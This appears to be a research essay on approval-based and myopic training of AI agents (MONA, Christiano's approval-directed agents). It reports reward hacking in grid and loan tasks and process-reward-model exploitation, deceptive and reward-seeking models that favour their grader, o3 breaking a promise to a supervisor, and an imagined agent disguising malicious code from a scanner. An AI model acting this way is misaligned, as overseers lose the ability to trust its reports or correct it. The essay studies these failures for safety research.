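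The researchers tested an outcome-based method in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which no longer learned, and based approval on whether the copy made the correct decision. As in decoupled approval, the agent can't coordinate with its future self. But the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to use nationality without any explicit mention of it. The decisions once again changed when the researchers changed the nationality, which showed that the cheating had returned even though the agent still looked only one step ahead.

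This supports the ranking's general direction, but the researchers have not tested its six levels against one another. The result also conflicts with some advice in *RLHS*, where Liang and colleagues used simulated results to make ratings more honest. Forecasts and simulated results address different failures. Simulated results help when an agent misleads the overseer about what will happen, as the shopping assistant did, but they do harm when the agent can influence whoever acts next in the simulation. Farquhar and colleagues would keep using forecasts and counter single-step deception with other methods, such as AI assistants for the overseer.

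In the comments on the researchers' post, Rohin Shah, who worked on *MONA*, suggested one small exception, which was to let the overseer see the immediate result of each action. Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant and the overseer carelessly approves of a click on "Menu". Once the menu appears, the overseer can see the mistake and approve of going back. Shah expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but still able to finish the booking. Over a long task, the overseer can correct small errors in approval this way, provided that each error is visible and reversible.

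### An overseer that has to learn

In the grid experiments, approval came from an exact calculation, sometimes with random errors added. A real overseer's errors would be more systematic. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the calculation with two simple statistical models trained on recorded episodes. One predicted the chance that an action belonged to the intended behavior, and the other the chance that it belonged to the cheat. The approval was the difference between these two predictions.

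| | Episodes with cheating | Episodes with intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, published run | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, published run | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath read the first two rows from data that the original researchers had released, so they are not a new replication. In the third row, the agent neither cheated nor succeeded in about 88% of episodes.

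Heath trained these agents for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The run in the table had 1,536 steps, enough for only about 30 full-length episodes of 50 steps. The agent had barely learned to push a box, so it had little chance to learn to block the camera with one. Most of the results also come from a single run. Heath acknowledges these limits and attributes the poor performance mainly to too little training. With more training, the agent might learn the task or start to cheat.

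Another limitation is that one of the two models had to recognize the cheat, so its training data had to include examples that someone had labeled as cheating. MONA was meant for cases in which nobody can label such examples. An informative follow-up would train the overseer only on intended behavior, give the agent the full million steps, and test whether the agent finds actions that the overseer wrongly approves.

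### Giving up move 37

In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a brilliant move, the 37th, that baffled expert players and looked like a blunder. An overseer who rated moves by how well they seemed likely to turn out would have given it a low rating, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so players could trust that a strange move which won was a good one. But when the reward may be flawed, a strange strategy with a high score could be a good one or could be exploiting a flaw, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

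An agent trained with MONA can do things its overseer couldn't. It can work faster and on a larger scale than a person, and it can propose an unfamiliar idea and explain why it should work. In the loan task, the agent's true performance rose well above its starting level. But the overseer has to approve of an idea before seeing it succeed, and it won't understand some of the best ideas well enough to do that.

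For this reason, the researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems. They think developers can still notice most reward hacking and change the reward to discourage it. They worry about agents that learn to evade the people checking them. They imagine an agent that earns money by sending malicious emails until a scanner catches the code. Ordinary training against the scanner may teach it to disguise the code instead of stopping. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing from the disguise unless the overseer thinks it is useful. The overseer does not need to have thought of this trick beforehand to see no value in it.

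In the post, Farquhar described the larger aim as building AI systems that "go just hard enough", and called this a satisficing design. MONA fits that description loosely, because it still trains an agent to take the top-rated action at each step rather than to stop at a good enough score. It reduces optimization by limiting how far ahead the agent's own search reaches, but within a single step the pressure to find the overseer's mistakes is as strong as before.

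### Judges of mathematical reasoning

Developers of language models have much more experience with that pressure, some of it from training with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Unlike MONA, most of this training lets later scores count toward earlier steps or combines the step scores into one score for the whole solution. But it shows how reliable a learned judge of steps remains when another model trains against it.

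The Chinese company DeepSeek decided that such judges were not reliable enough. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with fixed rules that checked final answers and their format, and used no learned judge of either steps or results. It had found that models exploit learned judges during large-scale training, and that retraining the judges takes substantial resources. Training with the rules raised accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. For general requests, which have no answer key, DeepSeek did use learned judges of whole responses, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training with them risked reward hacking.

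An earlier version of DeepSeek's account was blunter about judging steps. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek wrote in that version that a learned judge of steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that people find it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

"Inevitably" may be too strong, since the result depends on how developers use the scores. When Cheng and colleagues scored each solution by its worst remaining step instead of adding up the step scores, training no longer collapsed at the start and stayed stable for over 200 updates. Around the 270th, however, the judge's scores rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. Because the judge processed each solution from left to right, it gave a harmless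 opening a high score without any information about whether a solution would follow. The same failure occurred in every experiment that relied on the judge alone.

Training one step at a time would also have prevented the early collapse, because it never adds up scores. It might not have prevented the later failure, because a polite phrase that earns a high score by itself is a single-step hack, which this training would still reward.

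Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found similar behavior with two publicly available judges. They trained a small language model on competition problems, using only a judge's scores as the reward. The first judge, Qwen, looks for the first mistake in a solution, and they used the lowest score it gave to any step. Within 100 updates, the model earned a perfect score by writing a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and its accuracy fell to zero.

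The second judge, Skywork, is closer to a MONA overseer because it estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed. The model's score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 4%. It had learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. To measure how much of the gain came from style, the researchers had another model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. On a new set of problems, rewording lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The average before training was 0.246, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

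A judge can ignore most changes in wording and still be easy to exploit. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded existing solutions, Qwen's scores usually changed by less than 0.1, yet training produced an empty sentence that Qwen rated as perfect. They ran the rewording test only on a larger version of Skywork than the one they used for training. A developer who checked Hugh's ratings only on typical proposals could likewise miss the proposals that exploit him. The experiment may exaggerate the danger, though, because the problems were so hard for such a small model that it had little chance of raising its score by reasoning correctly.

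Some of these errors come from how developers train the judges. Paying people to label every step is expensive, so developers often have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and label the step by how often the model reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong step then gets a high label if the model later corrects itself, and a right step gets a low one if the model later makes a mistake. MONA excludes such labels for a related reason, since they depend on what actually happens after the step. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that wrongly approving a plausible step does more harm than wrongly rejecting a good one, because the model then builds on the mistake.

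Step scores can still help if developers don't rely on them for too long. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes agents that learned to edit video from a mixture of step scores and a score for the finished result. With a fixed mixture, the step scores kept rising after the 30th update, but the results got worse. The agents kept inspecting the video and gathering evidence, which the judge scored highly, and often stopped before producing anything. When the researchers phased out the step scores between the 20th and 30th updates, the agents averaged 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as agents trained only on results (0.559). On a fourth type, they improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 for agents trained only on results.

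Cheng and colleagues avoided the late failure by basing a tenth of the training on correct final answers. This remedy is the opposite of MONA's, since it lets real outcomes back into training to correct the judge's mistakes. It suits mathematics because a model can't change the answer key. In the grid task, however, the agent could block the camera meant to check the outcome, and rewarding the outcome taught it to do so.

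## Whether the agent comes to plan for outcomes internally

MONA controls which behavior earns an agent a high score, but not how the agent works out what to do. Suppose Arthur plays chess and has to predict how Hugh would rate a move after three hours of thought. Hugh would spend much of that time looking ahead, so Arthur may have to look ahead too. It also has to decide which lines of play to examine and when to stop, and it presumably makes these choices because they help it predict well. So even if Arthur only compares ratings, part of it may search and plan.

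### Approval for thoughts as well as actions

Christiano raised this problem in the 2014 essay and suggested that Arthur's internal decisions could follow Hugh's approval too. Arthur would then run a calculation because Hugh would rate that calculation highly. In *Abstract approval-direction*, preserved on Arbital, he compares two standards for internal decisions:

- Every internal decision serves M(s, a), the approval of the action that Arthur finally takes.
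- Each internal decision i has its own approval function, Mᵢ, which ranks the options available at that point.

Suppose Arthur is writing an email and could first look for phrases that Hugh tends to misread. Under the first standard, the search is worthwhile if it leads to a higher-rated email. Under the second, Hugh rates the search itself, presumably low. Christiano therefore claimed that an internally approval-directed agent would not try to exploit errors in Hugh's ratings, and that Hugh might prefer it to an agent that simply maximizes his approval.

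This would stop Arthur from looking for mistakes, but Arthur would still send the most overrated of ten equally good emails. One reader objected that the proposal only moves Hugh's errors down a level. Hugh might approve of "study which phrases Hugh responds to" because it sounds like a way to communicate clearly. A reply in the same discussion accepted that Hugh needs to be smarter than whatever generates the options, which is what amplification is for.

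There is also a regress, because Arthur has to predict Hugh's rating of a calculation to decide whether to run it, and that prediction takes further calculations. Christiano answered that approval stops making sense at the lowest level, where a program moves data from one register to another because that is the next instruction. A goal-directed agent also follows instructions at that level. Its designers choose instructions and rules of thumb that tend to serve its goal, and the designers of an approval-directed agent would likewise choose ones that tend to produce approved behavior.

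His example was a function he had written that used a simple rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. The rule worked only moderately well. He could instead have labeled some cases "use method A" or "use method B", trained a model to predict his choice, and had it query him when its prediction was uncertain.

This works for decisions that a person can recognize and label, but most internal steps in a neural network are not decisions of this kind. A training algorithm called backpropagation adjusts them all according to their effect on the final score. Christiano noted that one can describe this as a crude way of deriving each Mᵢ from M, but that if it is too crude, the designers unintentionally end up with the first standard.

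He thought even that would probably be acceptable. A flaw in Arthur's internal reasoning would have to cause irreversible harm while Arthur was choosing a single action, and any harmful action would still get a low rating. He could think of one possible exception, in which someone threatens the part of Arthur that manages its memory until it forgets a critical fact, but he did not take this very seriously.

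Christiano's argument is stronger for an agent that thinks briefly and then acts than for one that runs programs and searches the web before it answers. He allowed for this by suggesting that the "action" could include everything the system does that might affect the outside world. But Hugh then has to judge a long record of activity instead of one proposal.

### One-step training and long-term thinking

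Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah disagreed about whether training on approval is worthwhile, but they agreed that it probably doesn't make an agent think only one step ahead. If Hugh's ratings reflect later results, planning ahead helps an agent predict those ratings. Shah did not count short-term thinking among the main benefits of such training. Ngo added that nobody had defined "myopic thinking" very precisely.

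The distinction matters because two agents can earn the same ratings for different reasons. One phones the body shop because it predicts that Hugh will approve of the call. The other wants a pink car, and Hugh happens to approve of the steps that lead to one. If Hugh changes his mind and would rate "leave the car blue" highest, the first agent stops, but the second has a reason to continue or to hide what it is doing from Hugh.

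Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, told Ngo that he cared much more about how an agent thinks than about whether its training is myopic. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) calls a model myopic if it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches an overseer's answer, and non-myopic if it chooses its output for the consequences. For example, a non-myopic model that advises its own overseer might make its advice simpler and less useful to make the overseer easier to predict.

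Hubinger argued for checking directly whether a model is myopic because deception is hard to detect. A deceptive model behaves well so that its developers will leave it alone, and it may hide its reasons from anyone who inspects it. But a myopic model, which ignores the consequences of its output, has no reason to deceive. If inspectors could confirm that a model is myopic, they would not have to look for deception, and Hubinger hoped that confirming myopia would be easier. He proposed that a person regularly inspect the model during training, with help from an earlier version of it. He acknowledged that a deceptive model might still fool even a more capable overseer.

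Checking whether Arthur plans for outcomes is harder than looking for signs of planning. Arthur needs to know that the shop closes on Friday because Hugh's ratings depend on it. An inspector who finds this forecast inside Arthur still has to work out whether Arthur uses it to predict Hugh's ratings or to get a pink car.

Hubinger gave an example of how the two kinds of thinking could differ. A model that imitates another agent will copy the agent's strange habits, while a model that pursues the agent's goal directly will drop any habits that don't help. Another participant asked why one-step training would produce the imitator, since if the overseer is pursuing a goal, a model that pursues the same goal could often give the same answers. Shah, Ngo and Abram Demski all saw benefits in myopic thinking, but doubted that myopic training would lead to it.

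### Could the predictor have a goal of its own?

An older argument holds that even a pure predictor could be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, trace it to Yudkowsky's writing in 2008. Predicting a person very well may require deciding what to pay attention to and think about. Whatever part of the predictor makes these decisions must aim at accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control of the world's resources, so that part might try to seize control to predict better.

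Cohen and Hutter reply that making an accurate prediction is a short-term goal, for which seizing control is less useful. Their main reply is that a goal-directed part that learns well would see no way to take over anything, because it would believe that its choices affect only the calculation under way, until the prediction is finished. It could instead believe that its choices also affect the computer and, through it, the rest of the world. Both beliefs fit everything the part has experienced, because its choices have never had a visible effect outside the calculation before it ended. A good learner prefers the first belief because it is simpler.

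The complex view needs an extra rule, which adds to its complexity. To compare its options, the goal-directed part would have to use this rule to insert each hypothetical choice into its model of the world. One might object that the rule isn't extra, because the predictor must already model the Earth to predict people, and the Earth includes the computer that runs it. Cohen and Hutter answer that modeling what a computer actually does is different from modeling what would happen if it did something else.

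This is a good reply for a predictor that runs in isolation. It is weaker if Arthur can search the web or question Hugh before predicting a rating, because the predictor's earlier choices then have visible effects outside the calculation.

Cohen and Hutter also defend a narrower design than Christiano's, a system trained to imitate a human. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation. This makes imitation a safe target for training. Arthur, Christiano's approval-directed agent, instead uses its predictions to find the top-rated action, which may be something no person would do. That action could be dangerous even if the predictor is harmless.

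### Selection from outside the training rule

Sometimes the incentive to plan comes from a second process around the training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They built a simple game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate with its future self or defect. Cooperating lowers the present reward but raises the next one by more. The learners had a discount factor of 0, so their own training gave them no credit for later rewards, and they should have learned to defect.

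The researchers then added an outer loop. One version used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces weaker ones with copies of stronger ones. The learners now tended to cooperate. Suppose cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A learner that always cooperates then averages half a point more per step than one that always defects. That gain plays no part in the inner training, but it affects which learners the outer loop copies.

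Krueger and colleagues reduced the effect by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner no longer benefited from its own earlier cooperation. Such swaps are easier in a simulated game than in a job where Arthur works only for Hugh for months.

Developers can create an outer loop without meaning to. If they train twenty versions of Arthur on individual steps and keep the one whose users are happiest after a month, they have selected for month-long results. A single choice among twenty provides at most 4.3 bits of selection, which is enough to favor one simple habit over another but far too little to produce a planner from scratch. The danger is greater if some versions already plan for outcomes, or if developers repeat the selection many times.

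Researchers have since looked more closely at how selection works inside ordinary training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to track how traits spread. In its simplest form, if training makes each kind of response more common in proportion to its reward r, the average amount of a trait z changes by

Cov(r, z) / average r

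where Cov is again the covariance, so the trait spreads if responses with more of it tend to earn more reward. In a toy example, the reward depended only on the hidden quality of an action. A trait that was correlated with quality spread even though the reward never mentioned it, and one that was negatively correlated became rarer. A trait that no response displayed could not spread at all.

Planning could spread in Arthur in the same way. Suppose 10% of its responses involve thinking about long-term results, and Hugh rates these 0.8 on average and the others 0.6. Planning rises to 12.9% of responses after one round and about 66% after ten, even though Hugh has rated only single steps and may never have seen the planning.

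### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

A model can also earn high scores by working out what its grader wants. On a single task, this may be no better than a simple habit, but it also works on other tasks. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls the framework Trait Selection Decomposition and predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

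Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a model starts out a million times more likely to use a habit suited to the task than to reason about its grader, and it trains for 200 rounds in total. Each round on a task multiplies the strength of that task's habit and the strength of reasoning about the grader by 1.1. A habit therefore grows only when the model trains on its task, while reasoning about the grader grows in every round.

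| Number of different tasks | Rounds per task | Which is stronger at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | The habit, by a factor of 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 100 | The habit, by a factor of about 73 |
| 4 | 50 | Reasoning about the grader, by a factor of about 1.6 |
| 10 | 20 | Reasoning about the grader, by a factor of about 28 |

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model. Even if reasoning about reward starts out rarer, enough variety in training still lets it dominate. A commenter pointed out that this depends on learning from one task carrying over to the others. If it carries over only weakly, variety helps much less. The habits that compete with reasoning about reward could also be general ones, such as reading instructions carefully, and these would gain from variety too.

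Adding more kinds of errand to Arthur's training therefore doesn't necessarily make Arthur care about the errands. It may make working out what Hugh will approve the most useful thing for Arthur to learn. Christiano wanted Arthur to do that, but not to pursue high ratings as a long-term goal.

### Measuring who the model tries to please

The most direct evidence is that o3 increasingly favored its grader's preferences over users' as its reinforcement learning went on. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured this in four versions of the model by training pairs of copies on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies followed the grader,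 the first would use single quotation marks and the second would use double ones.

The researchers set the two preferences against each other because their first method had failed. When the documents described only one party's preference, a model might infer that everyone shared it and then adopt the grader's style to please users.

They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law with one another on three questions of coding style, using 36 trained copies of each version of o3. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against each of the other three, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Preferences among the other three changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any belief the documents taught them.

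A second experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set claimed the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
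|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it learned from any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task didn't create the dishonesty. The belief that the grader rewards honesty had a larger effect and nearly eliminated the dishonesty. In a separate test that tempted the model to falsify a report, the late version's behavior again depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early version's did.

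Reading the model's reasoning would have revealed only part of its reward-seeking. In tests designed to bring out this behavior, the early and late versions discussed the grader in 30–32% of their written reasoning but took actions aimed at it in 39–42% of cases.

The trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Learning to cheat on coding tests also affected another open model, Kimi K2.5, much less than it affected gpt-oss-120b. On one question of style, Kimi's average shift toward the grader rose only from 2 to 15 percentage points. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The o3 result is good evidence that training on scores can make a model more attentive to its grader, but not that it always will.

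### Is a grader-pleasing model the agent Christiano described?

The late version of o3 was mostly honest when it believed that its grader valued honesty, much as Arthur would be if Hugh valued honesty. But the grader in those documents was an automatic program for scoring code, not a person who had considered the action at length. A model that follows such a grader inherits all its blind spots, and the developers' wishes don't correct them. In the honesty experiment, OpenAI's leadership represented those wishes, and the late version usually sided against the leadership.

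The two agents may also behave differently when nobody is grading. Christiano's rule uses the rating Hugh would give, which is defined even if he never looks. A model that aims for an actual score has no target when there is no grader. Another model may seek the grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as keeping its developers from changing it, and stop when the grader can no longer affect that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* counts both kinds of model as reward-seekers because both follow the grader while it has influence.

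*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes the desire for reward as one of several motives that training could favor because they lead a model to do well in training. Redwood expects real models to have blurred mixtures of these motives. According to its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, the misbehavior of current models increasingly fits this description but is still somewhat incoherent. If that is right, it may be too early to ask exactly which rating a model is trying to get.

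The answer matters a great deal for mild optimization, though. Suppose Arthur can do its work honestly and get a rating of 0.9 for this step and each of the next ten. Or it can spend this step making Hugh easier to please, which gets 0.2 now and 1 for each of the next ten steps. An agent that maximizes only this step's rating does the work, because 0.9 is more than 0.2. An agent that maximizes the total makes Hugh easier to please, because 10.2 is more than 9.9. The second agent is outcome-directed, because it aims for a long run of high ratings.

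Training one step at a time rewards the first choice, but people disagree about how much that determines what the agent will want. In the comments on *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant worried that a setup meant to produce only short-term desires might accidentally produce long-term ones too. Another agreed and saw this as a reason to use MONA even if ordinary training already has a fairly short horizon, but thought the argument showed only that the problem might happen, not that the approach was doomed.

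The experiments with o3 don't distinguish the two agents, because using the grader's favorite quotation marks is a good choice for both. Krueger and colleagues' game suggests a way to tell them apart. Researchers could teach a model that a low score on the current task would lead its grader to score later tasks more generously, then see whether the model accepts a low score now.
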